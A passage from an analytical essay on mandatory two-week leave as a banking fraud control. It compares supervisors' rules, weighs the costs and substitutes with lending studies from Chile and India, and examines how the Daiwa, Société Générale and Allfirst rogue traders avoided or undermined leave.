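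It was less clear whether banks enforced their own rules. On 3 February 2008, a month before the newsletter came out, The Independent's *Trading security* reported that the FSA was concerned about London banks that still failed to make traders take two consecutive weeks. The FSA's later visits gave some support to that concern. *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*, another Risk.net report, listed three areas in which firms themselves had identified potential gaps, including ensuring that traders took their mandatory leave, access to computer systems, and the handling of cancelled and corrected trades. The FSA was reassured that firms were making improvements. It seems that a good number of banks had a two-week rule in 2008 and knew that some of their traders were not obeying it.

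Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013. The Financial Conduct Authority now oversees conduct and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and the largest investment firms. Both have binding rules that require firms, in general terms, to maintain sound internal controls, and a bank can cite block leave as one of those controls.

### The European guidelines and labour law

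European supervisors worked on the same problem for most of 2010. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together the national authorities, had published draft guidelines in December 2009 on preventing losses from fraud, error and failed processes in trading. The proposed measures included two consecutive weeks' leave. Thirteen organisations responded to the first consultation. The replies still listed by the European Banking Authority, CEBS's successor, include those from Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas, Barclays and the French and British bankers' associations.

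Some respondents objected that two consecutive weeks of compulsory leave might conflict with national law, and they wanted the text to make such policies subject to local labour regulations. CEBS did not identify the laws concerned. They were presumably laws that give workers a say in when they take their annual holiday, since an employer that fixes ten days of it removes much of that choice.

CEBS gave two answers. The first was that national authorities would apply the guidelines on a "comply or explain" basis, so an authority in a country whose labour law ruled out compulsory leave could give that as its reason for not following the guideline. The second was that a desk holiday would be enough, provided that the employee had no access to the front-office computer systems, and CEBS amended the guideline to make this clear. An employee on a desk holiday is at work on normal pay and uses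 none of his holiday entitlement, so the bank does not need to interfere with his right to choose when to go away. CEBS's version is stricter than the FSA's, which only stopped the employee from valuing the book.

Labour law came up again in the consultation, over staff who move between the back and front offices. CEBS had proposed close monitoring of such moves, because a former back-office clerk knows which checks a false trade must pass. One respondent argued that labour law made close monitoring problematic and asked CEBS to delete the word "close". CEBS replied that the guideline concerned changes of position, and it clarified the wording.

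CEBS issued the final *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* on 12 October 2010, after a second, shorter consultation. In its announcement, it asked national supervisors to implement them by 30 June 2011 and to apply them in proportion to each institution's size and complexity. Sam Lee, head of operational risk in Europe at Royal Bank of Canada, told Risk.net that the guidelines left "wiggle room" for national regulators to go further, and gave Britain as an example (*Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*).

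The guidelines appear to be still in force. In October 2023 someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which took over from CEBS in 2011, whether they continued to apply. The EBA rejected the question in April 2024, saying it had already answered it elsewhere. The earlier answer, *Applicability of the Guidelines of the Committee of European Banking Supervisors*, concerned a different set of CEBS guidelines, on large exposures (loans big enough to endanger a bank if one borrower fails). But it stated the general principle that CEBS guidelines remain applicable unless expressly repealed, because the EBA, as CEBS's legal successor, had assumed all of its tasks.

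The supervisor of a bank in Frankfurt or Paris may therefore still ask about two-week absences. The EBA's answer does not determine what is required of a bank in London, because Britain has left the European Union.

### India and South Korea

The Reserve Bank of India requires consecutive leave for sensitive staff, while other supervisors recommend it. Its 2025 directions set a minimum of ten working days, almost the same as American guidance, but the leave must be unannounced. During the leave, employees may keep access to ordinary company email but to nothing else connected with their job.

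South Korean banks have a similar practice called ordered leave. The bank tells an employee at short notice to stop work, and others inspect his work while he is away. Both systems depend on the employer's power to decide when leave begins. The objection that CEBS heard in 2010 would apply even more strongly to them, because an employee who does not know the dates cannot plan a holiday around them. A European bank that wanted surprise could probably get it more easily by ordering a desk holiday without notice.

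### The main rules compared

A dash means that the supervisor set no specific requirement on the point.

| Supervisor | Length | Notice | Access during the absence | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (1996, revised 2025) | At least two consecutive weeks, and until pending transactions clear | – | No remote access; colleagues carry out no instructions | Guidance that examiners use |
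| FDIC manual | Two consecutive weeks | – | –; another employee does the work | Guidance; can affect the rating of management |
| New York (2022) | Each bank decides | – | Each bank decides, according to risk | Guidance; each bank must have a written policy |
| Oklahoma | Five consecutive banking days | – | –; another employee does the work | Binding state rule |
| FINRA (2008) | Typically ten consecutive trading days | – | No physical or electronic access | Suggested practice |
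| FSA (2008) | Two consecutive weeks | – | – | Recommendation |
| CEBS (2010) | Two consecutive weeks, or a desk holiday | – | A desk holiday must cut off front-office systems | Guidelines; comply or explain |
| Reserve Bank of India (2025) | At least ten working days | None | Company email only | Binding directions |

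## What forced absence costs, and the proposed substitutes

A bank that requires two weeks of leave must cover the absent employee's work, which is hardest for small banks. A large dealing room can usually spare one trader, but a rural branch may have only one person who can send a wire transfer. One contributor to *Two Weeks Vacation Rules* (2003), a discussion thread on BankersOnline, wrote that some banks cannot manage with anyone away for that long.

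The rule need not increase the total days people are away. A clerk with ten days' holiday will take ten days either way, but if she takes two separate weeks, her colleagues can leave much of her work until she returns. A contributor to *Two-week vacation requirement* (2008), another BankersOnline thread, said that a task could usually wait out a one-week absence, but someone else usually had to do it during a two-week absence. The same person remembered a comptroller who did everything himself. While he was away for three weeks, his secretary tidied his office and found a notice that the state had raised its tax on loan documents months earlier. Nobody else knew, and the bank had to go back through its loans and pay the difference.

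So the second week is expensive for the same reason that it is useful, which is that somebody else has to do the work.

Supervisors have mostly made allowances for small banks. The Federal Reserve suggests they use continuous rotation, and CEBS told respondents that smaller and less complex institutions might have more leeway. Examiners can also be flexible. One contributor to the 2008 thread had listed who would cover each position at a bank, its computer access and the other controls that applied. The bank's board then approved five business days away without remote access, and the Federal Reserve accepted the arrangement.

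The Reserve Bank of India, by contrast, extended its mandatory leave rule to regional rural banks and co-operative banks in 2021 and gave them six months to comply. Maharashtra Gramin Bank, a rural bank, then wrote ten days of leave without notice into its policy, but having the policy doesn't show that a rural branch can spare the staff. In 2015 the Reserve Bank had complained that larger banks were not implementing mandatory leave effectively.

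Small banks may also be the ones that most need the rule, because they have fewer people to check one another. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (2021) published an account of an experienced employee who handled payments for loans to dealers. The money passed through large suspense accounts, which hold sums that a bank has not yet assigned to the proper account. When something looked odd, people accepted her explanation because the accounts were tedious to check. When she took one of her very rare holidays, the person filling in had questions, and it emerged that the employee had been stealing and that the bank could not account for well over $100,000.

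### Control over one's own holiday

At a bank that gives two weeks' holiday a year, a two-week rule uses up all of it, so an employee who wants a Friday off for a wedding has to take it unpaid. In 2018 a banker at a small community bank complained in the same thread that the rule put the bank at a disadvantage against bigger neighbours that required only one week, and that it seemed to raise staff turnover, but gave no figures. Another contributor thought the only easy solution was to give everyone an extra week's holiday, but doubted that senior management would agree. Pay for the extra week would be about 2 per cent of a year's salary.

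Supervisors reply that the employee needs to be away from her duties, but not necessarily on holiday. The Federal Reserve accepts a temporary change of assignment in place of leave, and CEBS offered the desk holiday to respondents who feared a conflict with national labour laws. This works well for a bank that has other work to give her, but it doesn't ease the staffing problem, since someone must still cover her job for two weeks.

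### What happens to clients when their loan officer is away

A stand-in may also do the job badly. The best measurements of this come from lending. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, studied BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, from 2006 to 2008. Their data covered 187,000 borrowers and 480 loan officers in the bank's micro-credit division. The loans had almost no usable collateral, so officers visited each business to estimate what the owner could repay, and much of what they learned never went into a file.

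The bank assigned each new client to the first available officer at the branch, which made the pairing close to random. Drexler and Schoar then compared the same client's behaviour in months when the officer was present and absent, allowing for changes over time that affected all clients. They separately analysed 32 sick leaves (only the first for each officer, since later ones might have been foreseeable relapses), 34 maternity leaves, 26 dismissals and 15 resignations. The sick leaves are the best test because the illnesses were serious and unexpected, and their timing was unrelated to the clients.

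Across all four kinds of absence, a client's monthly chance of getting a new loan from the bank fell by 1.18 percentage points, about a fifth of the usual rate. Clients applied less often, and the bank approved fewer of the applications it received. The chance that an up-to-date client would miss a payment rose by 0.87 percentage points, also about a fifth. The table shows how these effects varied, in percentage points. "No clear change" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

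| Reason for absence | New loan from BancoEstado | New loan from another bank | Missed payment | Default by clients already over 60 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 5.98% | 16.92% | 4.04% | 33.26% |
| Illness | −1.19 | +2.15 | +0.95 | No clear change |
| Maternity | −1.03 | No clear change | +0.76 | +8.54 |
| Resignation | No clear change | No clear change | +1.16 | No clear change |
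| Dismissal | −1.77 | No clear change | +0.92 | +12.28 |

When an officer fell ill, clients borrowed more from other banks. Those banks evidently thought them worth lending to, so BancoEstado was losing good customers. When an officer was dismissed, the fall in lending may have been partly a benefit, because dismissed officers seem to have kept bad borrowers afloat with new loans, and their replacements stopped doing so.

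Drexler and Schoar conclude that absences are less disruptive when the bank can plan for them. An officer going on maternity leave has months to brief her replacement and can make loans before she goes. In the month before these leaves, clients applied to BancoEstado somewhat more often and took out fewer loans from other banks. Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice. They had a reason to hand over properly, since they were moving to other banks in a small market where people knew one another.

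The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Clients of officers on maternity leave did not turn to other banks, but their missed payments rose nearly as much as those of clients whose officers were ill, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Clients who were already badly behind defaulted more often during maternity leaves but not during sick leaves. Planning seems to have helped the bank keep its customers more than it helped the bank recover its loans.

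None of the absences was much like block leave. The sick leaves lasted just over two months on average and the maternity leaves more than four and a half. Drexler and Schoar counted officers as absent only in months when they worked less than two weeks, so someone who took ten working days off in a normal month would usually have counted as present. If the monthly effects shrank in proportion to the length of the absence, a two-week absence would lead an officer with the average 339 active clients to make about two fewer loans, and one or two more clients would miss a payment. Even these estimates may be too high, since clients who know when the officer will be back can wait.

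When officers fell ill, clients with larger loans or better credit scores lost much less access to new loans than others. A bank can therefore expect the most trouble where the officer's knowledge is not written down. Having head office cover for absent officers would probably make this worse. UCLA Anderson Review described research on American lending in which remote loan officers turned down more applicants than local ones, although the applicants were no riskier.

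The stand-in's own clients can also suffer. Goedde-Menke and Ingermann (2023) studied a wave of early retirements that left the remaining loan officers with borrowers from unfamiliar industries. Officers who became less specialised saw more defaults among the clients they already had. But they had taken on the new borrowers permanently, so two weeks of extra work should do far less damage.

No comparable study measures what stand-ins lose on trading books. A trader who knows her leave dates in advance can reduce the risk by closing or hedging positions that need constant attention. Supervisors offer waivers for when leave would come at a bad time. Waivers can't eliminate the cost, though, because leave reveals problems only if a stand-in handles the work. India's leave is unannounced, so it takes staff by surprise but leaves no time for a handover. Of the absences in Chile, it most resembles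 sudden illness.

### Why rotation led to more late loans in India

Rotation has a different drawback. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examined 43,771 crop loans that 44 officers made at 14 rural branches of an Indian bank between 2005 and 2012. The median loan was about $450, and farmers repaid in a single payment after twelve months. The bank moved each officer to another branch after about three years, so a loan made in an officer's third year usually came due after a successor had taken over.

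The main tests used the 29,353 loans from officers who moved on schedule. Loans that passed from one officer to another were between 42 and 48 percentage points more likely to miss their due date than loans that one officer handled throughout. Late payment was common at this bank, where 63 per cent of loans missed the due date and 27 per cent stayed unpaid long enough to count as non-performing.

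The pattern also appeared when Bhowal and colleagues used the expected date of the move instead of the actual one. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected tenure were 10 percentage points more likely to be late than earlier loans. The gap was 18 points for the last three months and 22 for the last month. These estimates are smaller partly because many of the earlier loans in the comparison also changed hands.

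A successor might have struggled only because he didn't know the farmers. To test this, Bhowal and colleagues looked at loans that should have passed to a successor but didn't because the bank had delayed the officer's move. These loans were still at least 15 percentage points more likely to be late than loans that nobody had expected to change hands. The same officer had handled them from start to finish, so the most likely explanation is that he took less care when he expected someone else to collect.

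Suppose a loan officer near the end of his posting could spend an afternoon in a farmer's village finding out whether her relatives would help her after a bad harvest. If he doesn't go and she fails to repay, the loan will be on his successor's list. Head office cannot tell whether he chose badly or his successor neglected to chase her, because the farmer has no accounts or tax returns that could settle the matter. Neither officer is likely to take the full blame, so neither has much reason to make the effort. Bhowal and colleagues had good evidence that outgoing officers behaved this way, but called their evidence on incoming officers only suggestive.

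Officers were more careful about facts a successor could check. For example, the bank knew which farmers had defaulted before, and officers close to leaving were less likely to lend to them. This fits earlier research at an Argentine bank with better loan documents, where officers' reporting improved when they expected a successor.

These findings are only weak evidence against a two-week absence. An officer who goes on block leave returns to the same borrowers and is still responsible for nearly all of their loans. Responsibility is divided only for the decisions the stand-in makes during those two weeks, and the bank can record who made them. The findings are much stronger evidence against continuous rotation, which the Federal Reserve suggests to small banks as a less burdensome option. Small banks often lend on personal knowledge, and that kind of lending suffered in India.

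### Daily checks and yearly absence

Critics also argue that daily checks should work better than an annual one. Suppose annual leave has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden position, and an automated check has only a 1 per cent chance on any given day. If each day's chance is independent of the others, the automated check has about a 92 per cent chance of exposing the position within 250 working days.

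The chances of detection are rarely independent, because a trader who has found a way past the check on Monday can use it again on Tuesday. At Société Générale, the controls produced dozens of alerts, and Kerviel explained them away. More alerts would probably have led to more explanations, whereas a trader on leave is not there to give them.

Banks have also objected to the attention supervisors give to rogue traders. In *CEBS CP 35 on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*, its response to the European draft, the British Bankers Association called rogue traders comparatively rare and said the draft neglected day-to-day risks such as poor systems and sloppy trading. The Association wanted supervisors to set outcomes and let banks decide how to reach them.

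Supervisors reply that a bank needs both kinds of control. The Federal Reserve says that banks should not rely on any single control to prevent fraud. According to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010), supervisors also told banks in the final European guidelines to enforce limits on each trader, record traders' voices, and build in warnings of breaches. These are reasons not to rely on leave alone, but they don't show that leave still adds enough once the daily checks are good.

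### What each substitute keeps and loses

The mildest proposal is one week off followed by a week in training or in an unrelated part of the bank. A consultant had recommended this to a contributor to the 2003 thread. The employee is still away from the job for two full weeks but uses only one week of holiday. The bank still needs a stand-in, but it gains a worker elsewhere in the second week, and staff who learn one another's jobs can cover for one another later. However, the employee is in the building that week, so a colleague can ask her about a puzzling entry. The bank also has to keep her out of her usual systems. One banker suggested having her sort mail, because mailroom staff have no access to those systems. Another replied that the mailroom at their own bank now processed deposits and loan payments.

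A desk holiday doesn't use up the employee's holiday entitlement, and it still lets someone else check the book. The trader is also nearby to help if the stand-in is about to make an expensive mistake. But being nearby makes it just as easy for him to explain away a false trade, and a friendly colleague might let him use a logged-in screen. A bank can reduce these risks by moving him to another floor and having someone from the risk department sit in on any conversation about the book, but the arrangement then has most of the drawbacks of leave as well as most of its benefits.

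Continuous rotation keeps any one person from controlling the records for long and trains several people in each job. It suits work based on hard records, such as balancing tills or reconciling accounts. If only two clerks can do a job, though, they will always take over from each other, and could hide something indefinitely if they agreed to. When lending depends on personal knowledge, rotation also risks the carelessness that Bhowal and colleagues found. A small bank could rotate its record-keepers and send its loan officers on leave.

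A surprise audit doesn't require a stand-in, and an auditor may understand fraud far better than a junior colleague would. The auditor can come at any time of year, including just before the month-end checks. But the employee is there to answer questions, as in the Oklahoma case, and can resume the concealment when the auditor leaves. Auditors therefore have to confirm balances and trades directly with customers and counterparties, which takes time. Bhowal and colleagues thought a detailed audit would probably cost more than rotation.

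Automated surveillance runs every day of the year and doesn't dictate when staff take leave. It can spot a pattern of cancelled trades across thousands of entries that a stand-in would never see. But it doesn't interrupt the work of keeping a fraud hidden, and it can only compare the records the bank feeds into it. Its value also depends on how staff resolve the alerts. If they send each one to the trader, he can explain it away, as Kerviel did. If they have to check it against the counterparty's own record, the bank gains much of what leave provides without sending anyone away. This seems the most promising substitute for trades that have an outside record, but it would do little for a position whose value rests on the trader's own estimate.

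Many small American banks seem to have chosen one week's leave on its own. It is easier to cover, but colleagues may put queries aside until the employee returns. The bank may also have to explain the choice to its insurer. According to the 2003 thread, applications for directors' and officers' insurance almost always include a question about whether the bank has a two-week policy.

### What critics and defenders would need to show

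A critic of mandatory leave would need to show that a substitute uncovers the same problems at a lower cost. Real frauds are too rare for a single bank to compare the two methods, but a bank could stage some. Its auditors could place harmless false trades in several books and ask willing traders to defend them as a rogue trader would. Half the traders would go on leave while the other half stayed at their desks under the proposed substitute. The bank would record how many false trades its staff found, and how quickly. If the substitute did as well as leave, the case for mandatory leave would be much weaker.

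Critics would also have to measure the harm from two-week absences. Banks already have the records needed to compare missed payments, lost clients and trading results during past block leaves with those for the same books at other times.

A defender of the strict rule has to justify the second week in particular. Banks could test its value by logging each problem a stand-in finds, the day it was found, and whether another control had already caught it. If stand-ins for a particular kind of job found almost everything useful in the first five days, the second week would be hard to defend for that job. New York's banks have been free to choose their own leave periods since 2022, so banks with shorter leave could compare their logs with those of banks with longer leave.

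Anyone defending the rule also needs some estimate of how much theft it prevents. A bank with 40 staff in sensitive jobs, each earning $60,000, would spend about $46,000 a year if it gave them all an extra week's paid leave to make the rule bearable. One contributor to the 2008 thread had worked at a bank that did not strictly enforce its one-week rule, where an employee who never took a holiday stole $225,000 over 18 months. The extra leave would pay for itself if it prevented one such theft every five years. But that bank's rule required only one week, so the case is better evidence for enforcing leave than for doubling it.

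## Traders who refused leave, worked through it or had cover

Defenders and critics of mandatory leave often cite the same frauds. Toshihide Iguchi hid losses at the Japanese bank Daiwa for eleven years and rarely went away for more than a few days. At Société Générale, a manager repeatedly raised Jérôme Kerviel's reluctance to take a holiday, but Kerviel kept working. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, went on holiday but reportedly kept trading from a laptop. Defenders say these banks never really tried mandatory leave, because nobody else took over the trader's book. Critics answer that enforcement is part of any rule, and that managers will usually find a reason to let a valued trader stay.

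### Iguchi's short holidays

In July 1995 Iguchi confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president that he had lost about $1.1 billion trading American government bonds at the New York branch. According to the Federal Reserve's charges against the bank (1995), he had covered the losses by selling securities that belonged to Daiwa and its customers. He ran both the trading department and the custody department, which looked after those securities.

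Usborne (1995), in the newspaper profile *Dark secret of Mr 52*, reported that Iguchi almost never took more than two or three days' holiday at a time. Time's *A Blown Billion* similarly reported that he took few holidays and hurried back after several days. Neither article cites a leave register, but by both accounts he was never away for close to two weeks. His managers had taken this as a sign of dedication, but after his confession they decided that he had been afraid of what someone might find while he was gone.

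Iguchi had good reason to be afraid. Bankers Trust, the New York bank that held the securities, sent a monthly statement showing what was left. The statements came to Iguchi first, and he threw them away and forged new ones on Bankers Trust stationery. The slips recording each sale also came to him.

Iguchi could safely be away for two or three days as long as colleagues left his mail on his desk. During a two-week absence, someone would probably have had to open it. The statements came monthly, so if a two-week absence started on a random date, a statement would have arrived during it about half the time. If the bank had sent him away for two weeks on random dates every year for eleven years, the chance that no statement arrived during any of the absences would have been about one in 2,000. But if Iguchi had chosen the dates, he could have left just after a statement arrived and returned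 before the next one.

Iguchi also had to keep customers from noticing the thefts, which he did by always finding the money to honour their holdings. A stand-in who received an order to deliver bonds that Iguchi had already sold would presumably have asked Bankers Trust for them and learned that they were missing.

All of this assumes that the stand-in took over both of Iguchi's jobs. If the branch had found someone to trade for two weeks but left the custody work for Iguchi, the genuine statement would have stayed unopened until he got back.

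Daiwa rotated staff sent from Japan between responsibilities, which might have moved Iguchi away from the records. But he had been hired in New York, and Usborne reported that local employees did not rotate in the same way.

### What the Osaka court made of it

Daiwa's shareholders later sued its directors, complaining in part that the bank had no system of compulsory holidays. If they were right, Iguchi had no leave rule to evade.

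The Osaka District Court rejected the complaint. According to Yamada's summary translation of the judgment, *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*, the court found that neither the lack of compulsory holidays nor the branch's handling of its mail, the subject of another complaint, was related to the directors' negligence. Had the branch required holidays and handled its mail differently, a colleague might well have opened the Bankers Trust envelope while Iguchi was away and discovered the fraud.

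The court thought a different control mattered more. In its view, the branch should have checked the balance of securities directly with Bankers Trust, without going through the custody department, and no other method was sufficient without this check. On this part of the case, it ordered Kenji Yasui, a director who had managed the branch, to pay $530 million.

The court was deciding whether the directors had broken a legal duty, not whether two weeks' leave would have exposed Iguchi, but its judgment still helps the critics' case. After Iguchi confessed, Daiwa finally asked Bankers Trust about the account and learned that the securities were worth $3.5 billion, not the $4.6 billion shown on his forged statement. The same enquiry would have revealed a shortage years earlier, even if no one had taken leave.

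But the branch had many chances to make that enquiry. It held monthly inspections, internal auditors visited, and outside accountants audited it every three years. According to the judgment, none of them compared the branch's books with a balance obtained directly from Bankers Trust. A defender of leave can fairly say that nobody made this simple check in eleven years. An absence could have exposed the discrepancy if someone else had dealt with Iguchi's post, without any inspector having to think of the check.

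### Examiners and the sister company

The best official record of missed leave in the Daiwa affair concerns Daiwa Bank Trust Company (Daiwa Trust), a separate New York bank that Daiwa owned. Daiwa Trust lost about $97 million on trading between 1984 and 1987, and at least some of the trades were unauthorised.

In *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*, Helfer (1995), the chairman of the FDIC, told a Senate committee in November 1995 that federal and state examiners had inspected Daiwa Trust ten times between October 1984 and January 1994 and criticised its policies and controls every time. Several times, they objected that management was not following an adequate policy of two weeks' uninterrupted absence. Helfer thought this failure could have contributed to an early breakdown in checks and balances, making the wrongdoing easier to start.

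Iguchi worked at the branch, which the FDIC did not supervise, and Helfer said only that the same kinds of weakness appeared relevant there. Her testimony is therefore weak evidence about Iguchi's own holidays, though it is good evidence about leave at Daiwa Trust.

This is also a problem for defenders of mandatory leave who expect supervisors to make banks comply. The examiners found that staff had not taken the required leave, recorded the failure, and found it again when they returned. A bank could apparently receive the same criticism several times without changing.

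Even well-enforced leave might have done little at Daiwa Trust once its traders had lost the money, because senior managers helped hide the losses by falsifying records and moving the losses to companies in the Cayman Islands. A stand-in who reported something odd to those managers would have been telling people who already knew. Block leave works only if the stand-in's report goes to someone who isn't involved in the concealment.

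Helfer testified that after Iguchi confessed, Daiwa's leaders similarly kept the losses from American authorities for almost two months and directed further transactions to avoid disclosing them. Iguchi's absence would have made no difference by then, because the leaders already knew about the losses.

The branch had also misled supervisors about another control. Examiners criticised it for poor internal controls in November 1992 and again in November 1993. Iguchi and other officials then led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody. The Federal Reserve charged that the reporting lines had not changed, and that he still controlled the custody work and some of the trading. A branch that could misreport who did a job could also have reported a holiday that nobody took. An examiner would have had to check login records, or ask the stand-in what he had done, to know whether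 an absence was real.

### The manager who asked Kerviel to take a holiday

Kerviel's hidden trading cost Société Générale €4.9 billion. According to press reports, he took four days of leave in 2007, although he spoke to investigators as if he had taken none.

The head of Delta One, the group of desks that included Kerviel's, was two levels above him. Société Générale's inspectors found that this manager had formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times, in February and November 2007 and at his annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned the death of his father, and the manager accepted this explanation. The inspectors concluded that the manager had raised the matter "without concrete effect".

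The assumption that leave would be enforced failed here. Kerviel's manager wanted him to go but let him decide. An honest trader might also have preferred to keep working after a bereavement, and only a hard manager would have insisted on a holiday. But the manager could instead have given Kerviel other work for two weeks and had a colleague run the book.

The request in February came while Kerviel had no immediate boss. The previous one had resigned, and the post stayed empty from 12 January to 1 April 2007. The head of Delta One made no temporary arrangement to supervise the desk. During this gap, Kerviel began to build a hidden bet that German shares would fall. It stood at about €850 million on 24 January and €2.6 billion at the end of February. The position that caused the bank's losses a year later was €49 billion.

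If leave had exposed him in February 2007, the bank's problem would therefore have been much smaller. If it had exposed him in December, the bank might have had no trading loss at all, because his hidden trades for the year were then about €1.5 billion in profit. The loss came from his trading in January 2008.

### What a stand-in might have found

It is less certain that two weeks away would have exposed Kerviel. He worked on a desk of seven people under a desk head, so colleagues could have covered his work. One of them used the same strategy in the second half of 2007. Both men bought warrants, tradable contracts whose value depends on a share index, from competing banks when the price looked too low. They then sold futures to protect themselves against a move in the index.

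The inspectors calculated that the strategy had earned about €3.1 million for Kerviel and €2.3 million for his colleague. But Kerviel had declared €25 million of profit from trading for the bank's own account, supposedly from this business. A stand-in who knew how little it made would have had a strong reason to ask where the other €22 million came from.

A stand-in would also have received questions from the risk department. The inspectors counted ten market-risk alerts involving Kerviel's portfolios in August 2007 alone. At that rate, he would have had to deal with about five in two weeks. Most of the alerts had only an indirect link to the fraud, and the risk department blamed recurring problems with the way the computer systems recorded trades. A stand-in might have believed that too, but he could not have given the department one of Kerviel's invented explanations, and he would have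 had to look at the trades before answering.

A stand-in from Kerviel's own desk might not have been fully independent. The inspectors found that Kerviel had transferred €2.6 million of his earnings to other traders. They saw no direct link to the fraud and concluded that his colleagues did not know how he hid his positions. But a trader who had benefited from a colleague's results might hesitate to question how the colleague achieved them. A stand-in from another desk would have been safer, even if he took longer to understand the book.

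Kerviel also had methods that could last through a planned holiday. Some of his deferred-start trades took effect about 30 days after he entered them, so one could stay in the records for around 25 days before the back office asked for confirmation. A two-week holiday lasts 16 days, including the weekends on either side.

His manual adjustments to the value of the book could last as long. On 13 August 2007 he entered an adjustment of €72 million, and he removed it on 31 August, when the month-end checks were due. Ten working days of leave starting on 14 August would have ended before then, but on 21 August he added a second adjustment, of €344 million. This suggests that the first no longer hid enough. Although he could postpone the checks on a false entry, the amount he had to hide changed with the market.

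The dates of his leave could affect how easily the bank detected his false trades. The eight false forwards that eventually exposed him were first recorded with one of the bank's own subsidiaries as the counterparty. On 2 January 2008 he asked staff to record an outside broker instead, which led to the alert of 7 January. If he had gone on leave on the morning of 2 January, the forwards would probably have stayed with the subsidiary. The daily report of counterparty risk would not have shown them, because the bank counted no such risk on trades with its subsidiary. Staff would have had to find the problem in the monthly reconciliation between the two companies.

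Kerviel could not have started buying futures on 2 January if he had been on leave with no access to the systems. Ten working days of leave from that date would have kept him away through 15 January, leaving him only three working days to build the position he completed on the 18th. Leave could therefore have greatly reduced the loss even if his stand-in had discovered nothing.

### Cover from a colleague

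Kerviel's trading assistant could have undone much of this. The inspectors left it to the courts to decide whether he was complicit, but he posted several of the adjustments that hid Kerviel's profits, including one of about €1.5 billion on 10 January 2008, which Kerviel had requested the evening before. On 31 December 2007 he had sent Kerviel an email with a valuation of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line. The inspectors calculated the hidden profit on that date at €1.487 billion, and they thought nobody could have reached the figure in the email without knowing about the false trades.

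Even an assistant who knew nothing of the fraud could have kept it going while Kerviel was on leave, by answering the phone and entering what Kerviel told him to. In July 2007, the middle office asked Kerviel's assistant about a discrepancy in the accounts. The assistant asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged. He would probably have phoned Kerviel on holiday if a similar question had come up.

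The bank would therefore have had to give the book to another trader and tell the assistant to take no instructions from Kerviel, as the Federal Reserve advises. Preferably, it would also have replaced the assistant for the two weeks. A leave rule that treats each employee separately can fail because two people who always work together can protect each other by going on holiday at different times.

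### Rusnak's working holidays

John Rusnak hid losses at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. When the losses came to light in February 2002, the group first estimated them at $750 million and later reduced the figure to $691 million.

Rusnak went on holiday, but he reportedly had trading software on a laptop that let him deal from home and while he was away. This would have let him keep control of his book while he was out of the office. There are sensible reasons to give a currency trader such a laptop, since currencies trade around the clock and prices can move a long way in Tokyo when it is night in Baltimore.

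The bank had not cut off the trader's access, although the Federal Reserve had advised doing so since 1996. This is much easier to fix than a trader who refuses to take leave, because the bank can cut off access without persuading the trader.

Allfirst would have found it harder to provide a good stand-in. According to The Irish Times' *Rogue trader 'a bit cocky' but just seen as a 'regular guy'*, Rusnak was one of only two currency traders at the bank. He traded for the bank's own profit, while his colleague traded for clients. The colleague would have known the market, but might have had little practice valuing positions like Rusnak's.

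Those positions were also hard to question. Rusnak hid his losses with false options. An option gives its buyer the right to trade at a set price, in return for a fee called a premium. Rusnak entered the options in pairs, with the premium the bank was supposed to receive on one matching the premium it was supposed to pay on the other, so no money had to change hands that day. A stand-in would have had no missing payment to alert him. He would have needed to contact the supposed counterparties, or to wonder why anyone would make two trades that together cost nothing.

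A real absence might still have exposed Rusnak, particularly if Allfirst had brought in someone from its parent, Allied Irish Banks, to run his book. The currency business was small, and the whole treasury operation made up less than 3 per cent of Allied Irish Banks' profits, so the parent could have spared an experienced trader for two weeks. Using the only other currency trader in Baltimore would have been cheaper but less likely to expose him.

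### Whether a neglected rule is a weak rule

Defenders of mandatory leave have a good argument that these frauds did not test it. A test would require a trader to spend two weeks with no access to the book while an independent colleague ran it, and none of these cases shows that a fraud can stay hidden through that. According to the shareholders, Daiwa had no compulsory holidays. Kerviel's manager asked him to take leave but did not make him. Rusnak, by the usual account, kept working while he was away.

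Kerviel himself agreed with the defenders of mandatory leave. He told investigators that his lack of holidays should have alerted management, because a trader who takes none does not want anyone else to look at his book. He had an interest in shifting some of the blame to his bosses, but he also knew better than anyone why he had not taken time off.

Critics reply that banks cannot separate a rule from its enforcement. The manager who decides whether a trader goes on leave often depends on that trader for results. Kerviel's declared earnings in 2007 were €43 million, or 59 per cent of his desk's total. Spread evenly over 250 working days, those earnings come to about €1.7 million for a ten-day absence. A stand-in would have earned some of that, but a manager looking at these figures would have seen leave as expensive.

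Much of the profit was not legitimate, which strengthens the critics' argument, because a trader who inflates his results also makes it look more expensive to send him on leave. Iguchi reported steady profits that were just as false. Marc Cohen, a managing director at a hedge fund, told Time that on Wall Street, "when people make money, you leave them alone." If so, managers will be most reluctant to enforce leave for some of the people who most need to take it.

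This argument overstates the evidence that profit was the reason. Kerviel's manager accepted a bereavement as his excuse, and the inspectors did not report that the manager was protecting the desk's earnings. Daiwa's managers seem to have admired Iguchi's hard work. These motives are more sympathetic than greed, but they broaden the critics' worry, because a manager who would never excuse a trader from leave for making money might still excuse one who was grieving.

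These frauds are famous because they lasted long enough to become enormous. If enforced leave stops most frauds while they are small, the huge ones that remain will tend to come from banks that did not enforce it. Defenders of enforced leave would therefore expect to find refused and interrupted leave in these cases. But the same pattern could appear if many honest traders also skipped their leave and it made little difference to fraud. Three cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a fourth chosen in the same way would not help much.

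These cases show that a rule is likely to fail if it relies on a desk manager to insist on leave, because the manager may be busy, sympathetic or dependent on the trader's profits. FINRA gives a consistent example of a firm whose trader had not taken his full leave for several years, despite a policy. The critics are right about rules of this kind, and defenders should not leave enforcement to be settled later.

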